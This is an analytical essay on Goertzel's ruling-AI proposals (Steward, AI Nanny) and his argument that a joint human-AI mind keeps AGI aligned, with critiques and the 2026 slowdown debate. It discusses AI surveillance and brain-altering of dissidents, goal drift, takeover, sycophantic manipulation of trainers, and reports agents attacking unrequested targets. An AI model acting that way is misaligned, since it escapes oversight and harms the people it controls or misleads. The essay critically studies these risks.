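Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha because a ruling AI conflicted with his own values of growth, choice and happiness. He also thought the Buddha was riskier, so he wanted to postpone the decision. Researchers would first study AI systems below the human level to learn how self-improving minds behave, then explain their findings to the public. He thought people should then choose and hope for the best. If the dangers looked too great, they should build the ruling AI. If the dangers looked acceptable compared with others, they should build AGI as fast as possible and teach it good values.

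### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel's case for a ruling AI starts from a fear that technology might one day make it so easy to destroy all life on Earth that somebody of moderate intelligence would do it. He doubted that people would give up technologies they enjoy, or that education could rid them of violence and paranoia. Changing human brains or genes might work, but most people would refuse. Safeguards protect against one technology at a time. For example, the difficulty of obtaining uranium or plutonium protects only against nuclear weapons. A single technology without a good safeguard could kill everyone. He concluded that safeguards could only work if somebody watched the whole world, and he suspected that only an AGI could do this.

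He called this AGI the Singularity Steward. It would aim to keep human life roughly as it is, with improvements such as less disease and hunger. It would be only a little smarter than people, and would raise its own intelligence only if something like an alien invasion required it. It would search huge amounts of surveillance data for people who were plotting against the established order or whose thinking might lead to dangerous technology. He thought it natural for the Steward to depend on humans for its survival, which would give them some hold over it.

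Goertzel allowed that life under a Steward might be a kind of utopia. People freed from economic need could live in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, and growth could continue in harmless fields such as mathematics and music. He compared this with Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots place infinite value on human happiness and none on human will. A Steward could value free will at least as highly as happiness and overrule people only when their choices might endanger everyone.

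### Why stability is an easier goal

Goertzel called a Steward much easier to design than an AI that leads people through the Transcension. An AI that rewrites itself must keep its values through every rewrite, and nobody knew how to ensure this even with high probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of leaving the AI's values intact. The chance that they survive 100 rewrites is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that they survive 500 is under 1%. A Steward that never rewrites itself avoids this accumulating risk, and its builders can test the same system that will later hold power.

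However, if the builders gave the Steward a bad goal, its stability would preserve that goal too. The Steward would also have to keep learning about new technologies to recognize them, and it may be hard to stop what it learns from changing how it understands its goals.

Another drawback of the design is that the guardian has to hold everyone else back. Because it does not advance, it can stay in charge only if nobody else overtakes it. In Goertzel's proposal, the Steward would prevent the creation of any being intelligent enough to compete with it.

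### How the global brain enters

Up to this point in the essay, the Steward is an AI that stands above people, not a mindplex. Goertzel brought in the global brain because of politics. He expected that a particular power bloc would build any Steward to serve its own interests, unless the world's culture and politics became more rational and ethical or a fairly small group with good intentions built and deployed the Steward. He connected the change in culture and politics with the global brain.

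The AGI at the center of his Global Brain Mindplex would work much like the mediating AI of 2003, but with the thoughts of everyone on the planet. He compared it to a superintelligent collective unconscious that had come to life. The idea had excited him in the late 1990s. He later found it dull compared with the prospect of a Transcension, until he noticed that it could serve as the Steward.

The combined system would advocate Voluntary Joyous Growth while avoiding a premature Transcension. The mindplex is therefore a form of Big Brother, the ruling AI, that adopts the Buddha's values, rather than a third option. In Goertzel's final plan it appears only as a fallback in case self-improving AGI turns out to be too dangerous, and even then he wrote only that the Steward would "quite possibly" take this form.

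In this plan, people supply thoughts as members of the global brain and respond to what comes back. They also have a say in whether the Transcension begins, because the Steward's built-in rules would allow a move toward it only if both the Steward and the vast majority of humans agreed. Goertzel proposed this rule for Stewards in general and did not derive it from the mindplex. He gave people no procedure for changing the Steward's goals.

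The global brain also may not solve the political problem. Goertzel hoped it would help create the rational and ethical institutions that people have failed to create on their own. But it could not help until it was built, and he thought building it would take a group with a great deal of money and broad-minded ethical intentions. A power bloc could build a global brain too, and a system that gathered everyone's thoughts would be especially valuable to such a bloc.

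### Surveillance, dissent and consent

Goertzel conceded that a Steward would require Big Brother-style universal surveillance. He first argued that it would not need to control thoughts, only to stop actions that threatened the human race. But a few paragraphs later, he suggested that it might scan brains all over the world in real time to prevent murderous thoughts or thoughts about building self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might feel compelled to alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers, and he accepted that this might be the best option if the alternative was a dangerous Singularity.

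Scanning thoughts would also flag many harmless people. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning something catastrophic, and that a scanner identifies all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Many of them might be scientists who think about self-modifying AI because they are trying to make it safe.

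Basing the Steward on a global brain would make surveillance easier, because people would already be sending it their thoughts. It would also fit poorly with the definition of a mindplex, in which neither the whole nor its members may dominate the other. A whole that can rewrite the brain of a member who disagrees with it dominates that member, even if it leaves everyone else alone.

The consent rule looks more balanced, because neither the Steward nor the people could start the Transcension alone. But Goertzel did not say how large a "vast majority" is. If it means 80% of 8 billion people, 1.6 billion could undergo an irreversible change against their will. If it means 95%, slightly more than 400 million could block the change forever.

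He thought a Transcension would have more support, and so a better chance of success, if it let people continue living on Earth as they do now if they wished. But he doubted that anyone could keep such a promise, which left lying about it, persuading people that the risk was worth taking, or going ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion, through a long program of education, and said this reasoning "pushes strongly in the direction of the Global Brain Mindplex."

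The Steward would be one of the two parties whose agreement the rule requires, and it would also be supplying ideas to the other. Only selected scientists would work with it on Transcension technologies, so everyone else would have to rely on those scientists and the Steward to judge whether the passage was safe. A majority reached this way would be weak evidence that people had made up their own minds.

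### The AI Nanny

Seven years later, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposed a guardian that was not a mindplex. This AI would protect people from themselves and their technology for up to 200 years while they worked out how to create a superintelligence that shared their values. Goertzel chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves.

| | Singularity Steward (2004) | AI Nanny (2011) |
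|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | A bit above the human level | As far above humans as humans are above apes |
| Changes to itself | Stays as it is unless an outside threat appears | Strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence |
| Means of control | Surveillance, perhaps including brain scans | Surveillance, a huge force of robots, robot factories and automated buildings |
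| Need for people | Depends on them for its survival | None described |
| People's say | The vast majority must agree before any move toward the Transcension | Strongly inhibited from acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew in advance |
| End of its rule | No date | Hands control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years |
| Global brain | A possible form | Absent |

Goertzel based the Nanny on five premises. The first three, which support having some sort of guardian, are that nobody can halt the advance of technology, that technology lets people do more and more damage with fewer resources, and that people are becoming less able to monitor it. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than a machine likely to bring about a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgment that a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable, so the Nanny's rule has to end.

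Most of the differences in the table leave people with less power. The Nanny would estimate for itself what people would oppose, and opposition from 55% of them might not count as a strong majority. At the end of its term, control would pass to another AI rather than to people.

Goertzel admitted that the idea irritated him and called it odious in the way government is, but he found none of the objections to it compelling. One objection was that the builders might secretly make the Nanny obey only them. He answered that other people would then have a motive to capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger. Another was that somebody might discover a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took charge, too late to undo the mistake, and he answered it only with "Oops."

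The premise that a Nanny is easier to build has drawn the most technical criticism. According to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel replied to the stronger objection that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. He found this implausible because a Nanny avoids the problem of keeping an AI's goals fixed through radical self-improvement.

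A Nanny does not have to preserve its goals through thousands of rewrites, but its builders still have to state those goals correctly, and it has to understand them as the builders meant them. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He included an instruction for the Nanny to stay open-minded about suggestions that it had misread its goals, but conceded that it might misread that instruction too.

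He also thought that turning an AGI into a Nanny would be easiest if engineers could write its goals explicitly, as his OpenCog design allowed. He thought it might be much harder if the system copied the human brain and its designers only half understood it. The large language models of 2026 are closer to the harder case, since their behavior comes from training and engineers cannot simply read or edit a list of goals inside them.

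*First human upload as AI Nanny* raises the related objection that Goertzel's Nanny would still be superintelligent and difficult to control. It instead proposes a copy of a human mind running on a computer, which would be less different from the people it watched. This guardian would again include a human mind, but only one, whereas the global brain would have drawn on everyone.

A reader who commented on the 2011 essay suggested basing the Nanny's ethics on the whole online collective of human minds, much as Goertzel had proposed in 2004. In the essay itself, merging is one of the things he hoped to do after the 200 years were over, rather than a way of making the passage safe, as it had been earlier. He wanted many copies of himself, some fused with vastly more powerful AI minds and others still much as he was.

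David Chalmers suggested that if no Singularity occurs in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have abandoned the effort. Goertzel (2012) took up this suggestion in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, arguing that building a Nanny was one way this could happen. He now included a Nanny that prevents the Singularity forever. In the same year, Goertzel and Pitt wrote that people had choices besides throttling AGI and plunging recklessly into the unknown, so Goertzel had not settled on a Nanny as the answer.

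### The slowdown debate of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on AI developers to slow down. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Training would continue, but he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer.

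Goertzel recommended similar caution in 2004, when he too wanted time to study imperfect systems before anyone built stronger ones. But Amodei relies on companies, evaluators and governments to hold back development, whereas Goertzel had considered giving that job to an AGI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that AI leaders increasingly agreed a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone, which is the problem a Steward was supposed to solve. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development.

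Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Goertzel (2026) attacked the proposal in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He agreed that AI was risky and that companies were not careful enough, but he thought sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism. Some details in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* fit this suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei wanted any slowdown designed to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies. These interests do not make his warnings false, and a government with no shares to sell might want the same restrictions.

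Goertzel based his criticism on a theory of evil. Every mind, he argued, has drives to preserve its own boundaries and to go beyond what it has been, and evil results when either gets out of balance, usually in a struggle over limited resources. He said this can happen to people, companies, nations and "human-plus-AI collectives", and had happened to him more than once. He concluded that getting AGI into the right hands was not the main lesson, because good and evil dynamics run through everyone.

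If he is right, the theory counts against his earlier plans. One of his two routes to a workable Steward was a small group with positive ethical goals, which depends on finding the right people. A guardian mindplex would also be a human-plus-AI collective, so it could become grandiose like any other. Once in power, it would at least have no strong rivals, but its builders would be competing with everyone else who wanted to control it.

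In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel made the case for "decentralized acceleration", which a Nanny would have to prevent. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Naam (2026) likewise regards concentrated power as the greatest risk and argues that proposed remedies for misuse could lead to totalitarianism. He wants many AIs, with people using each other's systems to check them. He would reconsider if he came to believe that a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. The Steward and Nanny proposals both began from a similar fear that advanced technology would eventually let a few people destroy everyone else.

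## The argument that a joint mind keeps AGI tied to human purposes

The Steward and the AI Nanny would protect people by stopping anyone from building something more intelligent. Goertzel has also argued for a route that needs no guardian. If an AGI grows up in close union with people, he thinks, it will probably go on serving human purposes even when it has become far more capable than they are. He never set the argument out step by step, but it rests on five premises:

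1. Nobody can guarantee that an advanced AGI will be friendly, so people can only improve the odds.
2. An AGI that improves itself in constant contact with people is less likely to go wrong than one that does so alone.
3. People who take part in an AGI's growth can pass their values on to it, by teaching it and by working out together what it should aim for.
4. If people gradually become part of the machines, nothing alien takes over from them.
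5. The contact lasts until the AGI's values have settled, and after that the values hold without it.

Goertzel and Pitt supplied the first three premises in 2012, and the fourth comes from *The Consciousness Explosion*. Goertzel does not state the fifth in these words, but the argument needs it. He and Pitt expect self-improving AGI to outgrow any system in which people are a large part, so contact with people can shape only its early development.

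Goertzel and Pitt had in mind a tight link between AGI and the global brain, which is a looser arrangement than a mindplex. Their reasons would support almost any close contact between people and machines, whether or not the combined system had a mind of its own. Only the premise about people becoming the machines requires people to merge with them.

### Better odds instead of a guarantee

Yudkowsky had discussed designing an AGI that could be proved friendly, either mathematically or by very tight verbal reasoning. Goertzel and Pitt saw three obstacles. The proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would need an exact definition of friendliness, and philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. If friendliness depends on the AGI's surroundings, the proof would also need an exact description of those, which physics cannot provide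 because it has no complete and consistent theory.

Goertzel still thinks so. In May 2024 he responded to a paper on guaranteed safe AI with a post in his online newsletter, *Eurykosmotron*, called "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he said the bottleneck was the lack of a usable formal model of the human world. He added that even the much smaller job of translating known mathematics into formal logic is short of money, and that a friend trying to do it openly cannot pay for enough computer time.

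Goertzel and Pitt argued that a ban on AGI would fail, even if someone took all this as a reason not to build it. Governments would not give up useful software because it might be a first step toward AGI, and after a dramatic demonstration of AGI, some countries would go ahead for its benefits. Cheating would be easier to hide than a nuclear test. A failed ban might leave AGI to the countries that cared least about ethics.

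That is a defense of building AGI, but it does not show that any particular measure improves the odds. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the size of the improvement seems impossible to estimate. When Shapira asked for the probability that AI ends in disaster, Goertzel said there was no rational way to work it out and offered π percent. The premise that nobody can guarantee friendliness is probably the most secure of the five, but it gives no reason to prefer a joint mind to any other precaution.

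### Improving itself in company

Goertzel and Pitt recommended that an AGI do as little as possible of its self-improvement in isolation. They presumed that the more it interacts with human minds and other AGIs while it changes itself, the less likely it is to veer off in an unforeseen direction. They noted that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", which means confining an AGI to an environment with little access to the rest of the world. Contact gives people a chance to correct the AGI, but it also gives the AGI a chance to affect them, which boxing limits.

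They offered no model of how contact would help, but a simple one makes the claim easier to examine. Suppose an AGI's goals are a point on a line, with human values at zero, and each rewrite moves the point one unit left or right at random. After 100 rewrites the goals will typically be about 10 units away (the square root of 100), and after 400 about 20. Now suppose that people close a tenth of the gap between rewrites. The typical distance then levels off at about 2.3 units. With these invented numbers, even a weak correction keeps the goals close to human values as long as it continues.

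People can correct the drift only if they notice it and the AGI lets them. Goertzel and Pitt would therefore build in a strong motivation to consult others before each change. Rewriting itself could weaken the AGI's motivation to consult too, so the problem of keeping a goal intact through self-improvement remains, in a smaller form. Consulting people is easier to define than friendliness, and people would notice if the AGI stopped doing it. But a gradual decline in the weight it gave their answers might go undetected if it kept asking.

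A harder problem is that an AGI may change itself faster than people can review the changes. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects a massive increase in ability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI. He would expect it within a week, except that the AGI might be as careful about upgrading itself as he would be about sticking a soldering iron in his own head. If such a system rewrote itself once an hour for a year, it would make 8,760 changes, and a group of people who needed a week to understand each one could examine only 52. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that real consultation would slow self-improvement.

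Some small-scale experience comes from OmegaClaw, an agent that Goertzel's team built in 2026 and that can rewrite its own code while it talks to its user. It has occasionally disabled itself, and has sometimes badly misread a request and done the wrong thing. The team has since changed it to test each modification on a clone of itself. Goertzel regards the system as too limited to be dangerous, and the failures he describes are mostly blunders. Testing on a clone will catch a change that stops the program from running, but is much less likely to catch one that leaves it running well with a slightly different goal.

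Goertzel also found that OmegaClaw became interesting partly because it could look up facts on the Internet whenever its reasoning needed them. A similar but isolated system with limited data was less interesting. The connection that lets people influence an AGI therefore also makes it more capable, so it is not purely a safety measure.

### Whose values, and who works them out

An AGI could learn ethics from many people at once. Goertzel and Pitt imagined it controlling characters in online games, where it would be rewarded or scolded by human players and could watch how they treated one another. They wanted its teachers to live by their own principles and to fit their lessons to its stage of development. For example, an AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers will learn little from a lecture on justice.

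Not every player would make a good teacher, so they suggested giving more weight to people whom others accept. One rough sign of acceptance could be how often others come back to interact with someone. But this measures popularity, so it would also favor charming manipulators.

Feedback from many people already causes a fault in language models known as sycophancy. Schneider explains that users tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, so training on their feedback makes a chatbot agree with them. She adds that social media companies hold people's attention with streams of emotional material, which strengthens their existing beliefs. A chatbot could use the same techniques with detailed knowledge of each user. An AGI that did this would influence the people training it at least as much as they influenced it.

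In October 2025, Goertzel took a more hopeful view of the same systems in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He argued that machines can probably learn values, because training can meaningfully influence how language models behave. The evidence supports his claim about influence, but training also produced sycophancy, so much depends on which human tendencies the feedback rewards.

The other way to bring in human values is for people to agree on them first. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a highly intelligent program work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were. The AGI would act on those wishes where they agree. Goertzel and Pitt proposed coherent blended volition, in which people work out their shared values themselves, using technology that lets them talk seriously to one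 another.

Their example is Bob Jones, a man who often strongly wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method would leave the desire out because Bob wishes he did not have it. An earlier version of Goertzel's method would leave it out because few people share it, so it does not belong in a compact and consistent summary of what humanity values. If most people wanted to kill Martians but also aspired to peace, Yudkowsky's extrapolation might still remove the desire, while a summary of present values would tend to keep it. Goertzel objected in 2004 that people's wishes about themselves may be bad, and the same objection applies to wishes that people blend.

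A blend of views differs from an average of them. If half of a population wants a medical AI to tell patients the whole truth and the other half wants it to spare them, an average would have it tell half the truth, which would satisfy nobody. A blend might have it ask each patient how much they want to know, and both sides could recognize what they cared about in the result. Goertzel and Pitt required everyone to agree that the blend keeps enough of the essence of their own view.

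They took their evidence that this can work from Adam Kahane and Peter Senge's book *Solving Tough Problems*, which describes how people with bitterly opposed views explored possible futures together in great detail. The method helped South Africans find a peaceful way out of apartheid. Participants formed bonds, and talking about concrete situations got them past some of their slogans. Still, this happened among people who sat down together and shared a country. Goertzel and Pitt wanted the same thing to happen across the whole world, and they listed the ways in which the Internet was working against it in 2012:

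- People mostly dealt with others who shared their interests.
- Short messages left no room for a careful exchange.
- Personalized search results kept people comfortable in what they already believed.

Part of their remedy was more AGI. An AGI could moderate discussions between opposed groups, as a good moderator does on a mailing list. It could also facilitate the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts submit their views, read a summary of everyone's views and then revise their own. Many more experts could take part if an AGI wrote the summaries. For routine political decisions, the AGI could consult a profile of each person's beliefs, and bring in the people themselves when an issue became contentious.

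Using an AGI as the moderator is circular if the discussion is supposed to determine that AGI's values. Whoever summarizes a debate decides which disagreements look important, and these small choices add up, as they did when the vocabulary server published 0.6 instead of 0.5. A simpler program without goals of its own would avoid most of the problem but might not be able to do the job.

Goertzel and Pitt compared the two methods mainly on feasibility. They saw no strong reason to believe that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge, and they thought better discussion tools would be much easier to build than a program that could do the extrapolating. People who debate for years might not converge either, but they will know if they fail to agree on a blend, whereas they might have no way of checking a program's account of what they would have wanted. The tools would also have to arrive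 early enough to guide the first powerful AGIs. Goertzel and Pitt therefore wanted discussion tools and AGI to advance together, faster than computer hardware and programming tools, but they saw that hardware and programming tools attracted far more money than AGI.

### Becoming the machines

Teaching an AGI good values may not be enough. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis, whom Goertzel and Pitt cite, thinks a vastly superhuman mind would almost certainly not care about benefiting humans, and points to how people exploit less intelligent creatures. Goertzel and Pitt conclude that if he is right, people should either avoid advanced AGI or fuse with it before the gap in intelligence grows too wide. People who had become part of the AGI's mind would not have to depend on its kindness.

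Goertzel makes a bolder version of this claim in *The Consciousness Explosion*. He says the global brain, rather than any single program or robot, will become superintelligent. If people joined it gradually, they would be the ones carrying out any takeover.

These people might change along with the machine until their purposes were no longer recognizably human. The line of goals from the earlier example shows how this could happen without anyone noticing. Suppose that between rewrites the AGI moves a tenth of the gap toward the people, as before, but the people also move a tenth of the gap toward the AGI. The table compares typical distances after 100 rewrites.

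| Arrangement | From the AGI's goals to people's original values | From the AGI's goals to people's current values |
|---|---|---|
| The AGI changes alone | 10 | 10 |
| People correct it and stay as they are | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| People correct it and adapt to it | About 5 | 1.7 |

In the last arrangement, the people and the AGI agree more closely than in any other, but both have moved about five units from where the people began. After 400 rewrites they would be about ten units away and still in agreement, so the members would say yes every time they were asked whether the AGI shares their values.

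Goertzel and Pitt answered the worry about losing our humanity by saying that the concept of humanity has always been changing. We would hardly seem the same species to people of the distant past, given our phones, our massively connected world and our inability to hunt. Individuals change too, and we do not usually mourn the person we were ten years ago.

This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to change as such. But people mostly change through their own experiences and choices, and in a mindplex a large part of the change would come from a mediating AI with goals of its own. The argument is also meant to show that AGI would stay tied to human purposes, and those would be lost if merged people came to want whatever the machine wants, even if the union held. Keeping some people outside the union would be a partial safeguard, because they would preserve a record of what people were like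 before merging, although they would have little power to pull the others back.

Many people would stay outside the joint mind. Schneider points out that someone paralyzed in an accident may accept brain surgery, while the general public may not, and that regulators will insist on low risk. Implants could remain only a medical treatment. If one person in a thousand merged, that would be eight million people. The other 7.99 billion would face an intelligence far beyond their own that had never been part of them, so its takeover would still be alien to them.

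The eight million would probably not be a fair sample, because wealthy people and those who built the technology would find it easiest to join. Goertzel himself complains that Big Tech and selected governments are pushing toward a Singularity that they control. A mindplex made up of one company's owners and engineers would in a sense be tied to human purposes, but only to those of its members. Goertzel's argument therefore needs wide membership, which none of its premises ensures.

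### Raising everyone at every step

Cortese (2014) addressed unequal access in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that superintelligence is dangerous only when one agent has much more of it than others, because he roughly equates intelligence with the power to change the world. In his view, the safe course is to raise everybody's intelligence together, so that people become superintelligent relative to their past selves but not to one another.

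In his scheme, a self-improving AI divides its growth into steps. At each step it devises a test, something like the Turing test, to compare its intelligence with that of humans. It must then find a way to raise biological humans to its new level, by changing their nervous systems with biotechnology or other means. This is part of the work of reaching the next step.

Cortese saw that an AI could change itself more easily than a person could. An AI is software and can change itself by editing a file, but improving a brain requires knowing which changes would help and having the technology to make them in living tissue. Brains also have to change slowly, because too much rewiring at once might break the continuity between the old person and the new one. He proposed gradual uploading, which replaces the parts of a brain with simulations one at a time, until the person can change as easily as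 the AI.

He claimed that this avoids the need to design goals that survive repeated rewriting. The problem seems to remain in another form, since the AI must keep treating human improvement as a necessary step, and a rewrite could drop that requirement like any other. The AI also writes the test of whether people have caught up with it.

The scheme would also be slow. If the AI's part of each step took a week and the human part took two years, ten steps would take about 20 years. A rival that skipped the human part would finish in ten weeks.

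Cortese also argued that equality would make shared answers more trustworthy than those of a single superintelligence, because many separate minds would reach their answers independently and debate them. But if one AI designed everybody's improvements, everybody might share its mistakes. The improvements could also carry its preferences, which is another form of the worry about merged people.

Cortese insists on equality and wants no mind of the whole, whereas Goertzel's mindplex requires one, and his proposal leaves open whether its human members can keep up. Cortese also objected on principle to letting any single agent decide humanity's fate, however good its values, and that objection would apply to a mindplex with a powerful center.

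### Until the values settle

If an AGI is going to outgrow the people who raised it, its values have to be firm by then. Goertzel has looked for a mathematical reason to expect that they will be. In the debate with Shapira, he described an attractor basin, a range of starting points from which a system's values would converge on something compassionate. He wants to build the first AGI well inside that range.

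One way to make goals converge is to limit how much they may change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) considers a system with a metagoal, meaning a goal about how its other goals may change. Roughly, each change in the goals can be at most c times the size of the previous one, where c is a fixed number less than 1. If c is 0.8 and the first change has size 1, the next three can be no larger than 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. The changes can never total more than 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, so the goals converge.

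A system that can rewrite its goals might rewrite the metagoal as well. The paper therefore applies the same limit to changes in the metagoal. The system is not allowed to change the measure of distance, which determines whether a change counts as large or small.

A limit like this makes the goals settle near where they started, whether or not they were good. It also fits awkwardly with a mindplex. If people are supposed to keep teaching the AGI, they will sometimes want to make a big correction late on, perhaps because they have only just discovered a serious mistake. A strict limit would prevent this once the values had settled.

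Goertzel told Shapira that he had convinced himself mathematically that a beneficial superintelligence, if its designers gave it the right structure, would probably stay beneficial as it modified itself. Such a system might be able to simulate a relevant part of the world and predict the effects of a change to its own code before making it. He could not show the same for a roughly human-level system, which would have too few resources to make such predictions. He had also tried and failed to convince himself that an AGI that started out nasty would become kind.

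So the mathematics is least helpful during the early stage, when people have the most influence. This may be the best reason for a mindplex. Until an AGI can foresee the results of its own changes, outside judgment could help keep it stable. But people cannot foresee those results very well either, and by Goertzel's estimate they would have six to twelve months.

### Rivals, and networks that nobody designed

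Even if a mindplex works and its AGI consults people at every stage, somebody else can still build an AGI that consults nobody. If the standalone system doubled its ability every two months and the consulting one every four, then after a year their abilities would have grown by factors of 64 and 8 respectively. The Steward of 2004 was supposed to prevent such rivals by force, and the argument from joint growth has no equivalent.

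Goertzel and Pitt knew about this problem. They recommended a community of AGIs with similar ethics, whose members could correct one that began to go wrong. They admitted that the community would not protect against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent and changed its principles at the same time. Their partial reply was that a single member would find it hard to take over all the others' resources, and that the others might have time to respond, somewhat as an immune system does. This assumes that the member's lead would grow slowly enough for them to do so.

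Goertzel's other reply is that his group should build AGI first. Shapira asked him whether he would use a dial that made every research group reach its breakthroughs in half the time. He said he would, because he thought his own group would beat the others anyway. He does not expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, and hopes to win with volunteer programmers and the spare computing power of people's phones and laptops. Everybody else's safety would then depend on his group winning a race that the best-funded groups might well win.

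There may also be no identifiable rival. Schneider argues that ordinary commerce can produce a global brain. AI systems already surpass people in some respects, she says, and companies have strong reasons to connect them to search engines, e-mail, phones and cars. People who use these services become working parts of the network because they feed the services information and receive information shaped by them. She does not claim to know whether a full global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if present trends continue.

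Safety research mostly concerns one system at a time. A company can release a chatbot cautiously, watch how it behaves and adjust it. Schneider compares relying on this approach to studying a single bird to explain a flock. She warns that competing firms' products may form megasystems. No company or government has the authority to control such systems. Even if each firm gave its own product good values, the products might work against each other.

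Her network identification problem makes it worse. One app can serve several AI networks that each use its data differently, and some of the participants may be hidden. People connected to such a network could not tell where it begins or ends, so they would not know which minds were influencing them. Goertzel and Pitt's plan has people take part in order to guide an AGI, which is hard to do if they cannot identify it. Schneider names Goertzel among the writers whose older view of the global brain was utopian because they did not foresee manipulation on social media, cyberattacks or the difficulty of aligning AI.

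Goertzel can answer that these are the dangers of a network that grew without a design, and that a deliberately built mindplex with open software and many owners would do better. Openness would help with identification, because outsiders could inspect the parts, but it would help less with control. Schneider worries about interactions among many independently built systems, and spreading ownership does not reduce the number of systems. She doesn't consider a global brain bad in itself, and thinks it could warn people of disasters or give everyone access to knowledge, depending on how people build and regulate it.

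### Goertzel's case in 2025 and 2026

Goertzel's October 2025 essay was a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligence would kill everyone. Goertzel agrees that nobody can rule this out, but accuses them of sliding from "might" to "almost certainly". He also objects to the argument that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would not care about people. In his view, people will build AGI from human culture rather than pick a mind at random, and will start it off with some version of human values and the job of serving at least some humans.

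The essay also says that AGI is emerging inside an evolving global brain of people and computers. It argues that the important factors are the AGI's architecture, who owns and controls it, and what work it does when it is young. Goertzel thinks development by thousands or millions of people would be technically safer than development by a few, for reasons like those that often make open-source software safer. The essay keeps the parts of the 2012 argument about contact and participation but does not mention mindplexes.

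Goertzel now relies more on the claim that intelligence and values are connected. He says mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals do. Philosophers call the opposing view the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any set of goals. Goertzel told Shapira that the thesis is probably true in principle but irrelevant, because the combinations people fear are unlikely to occur. His comparison with animals rests on a few cases that evolved in similar ways. As de Garis pointed out, humans also farm and kill other mammals on an enormous scale.

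This confidence comes partly from a view of intelligence that Goertzel took up ten years earlier. He wrote in 2015 that Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture an AI as a machine that maximizes a reward, and so fear one that turns the universe into paperclips. He preferred the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, which organizes itself and keeps developing in close interaction with a complex environment. If intelligence works this way, an AI's surroundings will help form its values. However, a system that keeps developing beyond its earlier self could also outgrow what people taught it.

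The mindplex came up again in the 2026 debate, but at a different place in the argument. Goertzel divided the future into three periods: before AGI, between AGI and superintelligence, and after superintelligence. He sees the greatest danger in the middle period, when people will try to use early AGIs for their own ends, and he particularly fears an arms race between governments whose AGIs must improve themselves as fast as possible. He places the mindplex in the last period. It would be a network of superintelligences that exchange pieces of their minds directly and cooperate more closely than any human society, because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide things from each other.

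Shapira asked whether the AIs in this network would care about people, or whether the need to coexist would be enough to make the future good. Goertzel said that the individual AIs would have to care, and he agreed that combining selfish AIs might not help much. He later added that a mindplex could be malevolent. On this account, a mindplex takes on the values of its members, good or bad.

Goertzel compares instilling good values in an AGI to raising children. He would make compassion one of its top goals, build it to understand itself and others, and then work alongside it on useful projects while it matures. He thinks this would be about as hard as other big engineering projects, and that the difficult part is getting money for an AGI that is not meant for profit or war. When he said his three grown children had turned out pretty nice, Shapira replied that it was hard to tell how much of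 their compassion had been built in. Goertzel granted that children have an innate capacity for compassion and that engineers would have to supply it in an AGI.

People therefore still matter in his current case as designers, owners and teachers, but they could fill all those roles without sharing a mind with the AGI. In the 2003 account, people could themselves be members of a mindplex, but the members he described to Shapira are superintelligences that might care about humans.

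## Whether the human members would keep real influence

Goertzel's argument depends on people continuing to influence an AGI as it grows, and membership in a mindplex does not guarantee that. In 2003 he thought that belonging to a mindplex need not be more oppressive than belonging to a present-day social group. He wrote that a mindplex would control its members in more complicated ways, but not necessarily more restrictive ones, though he admitted to massive uncertainties. This claim is about the members' freedom, and people could be free to think and say whatever they like inside a joint mind without having any effect on what it does.

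### What influence could mean

The word "influence" covers several things that people might have in a mindplex.

| What people have | What it means | Someone who has this and little else |
|---|---|---|
| Being a part | The whole uses what they contribute | A driver whose phone sends its location to a traffic app |
| Improving the result | The whole does better with them than without them | A proofreader who catches a newspaper's mistakes but has no say in what it prints |
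| Being able to change or stop it | The whole would act differently if they wanted it to | An owner who can overrule every manager but understands little of the business |
| Having its goals track what they want | The whole aims at what they want, and adjusts when their wishes change | A small child with devoted parents |

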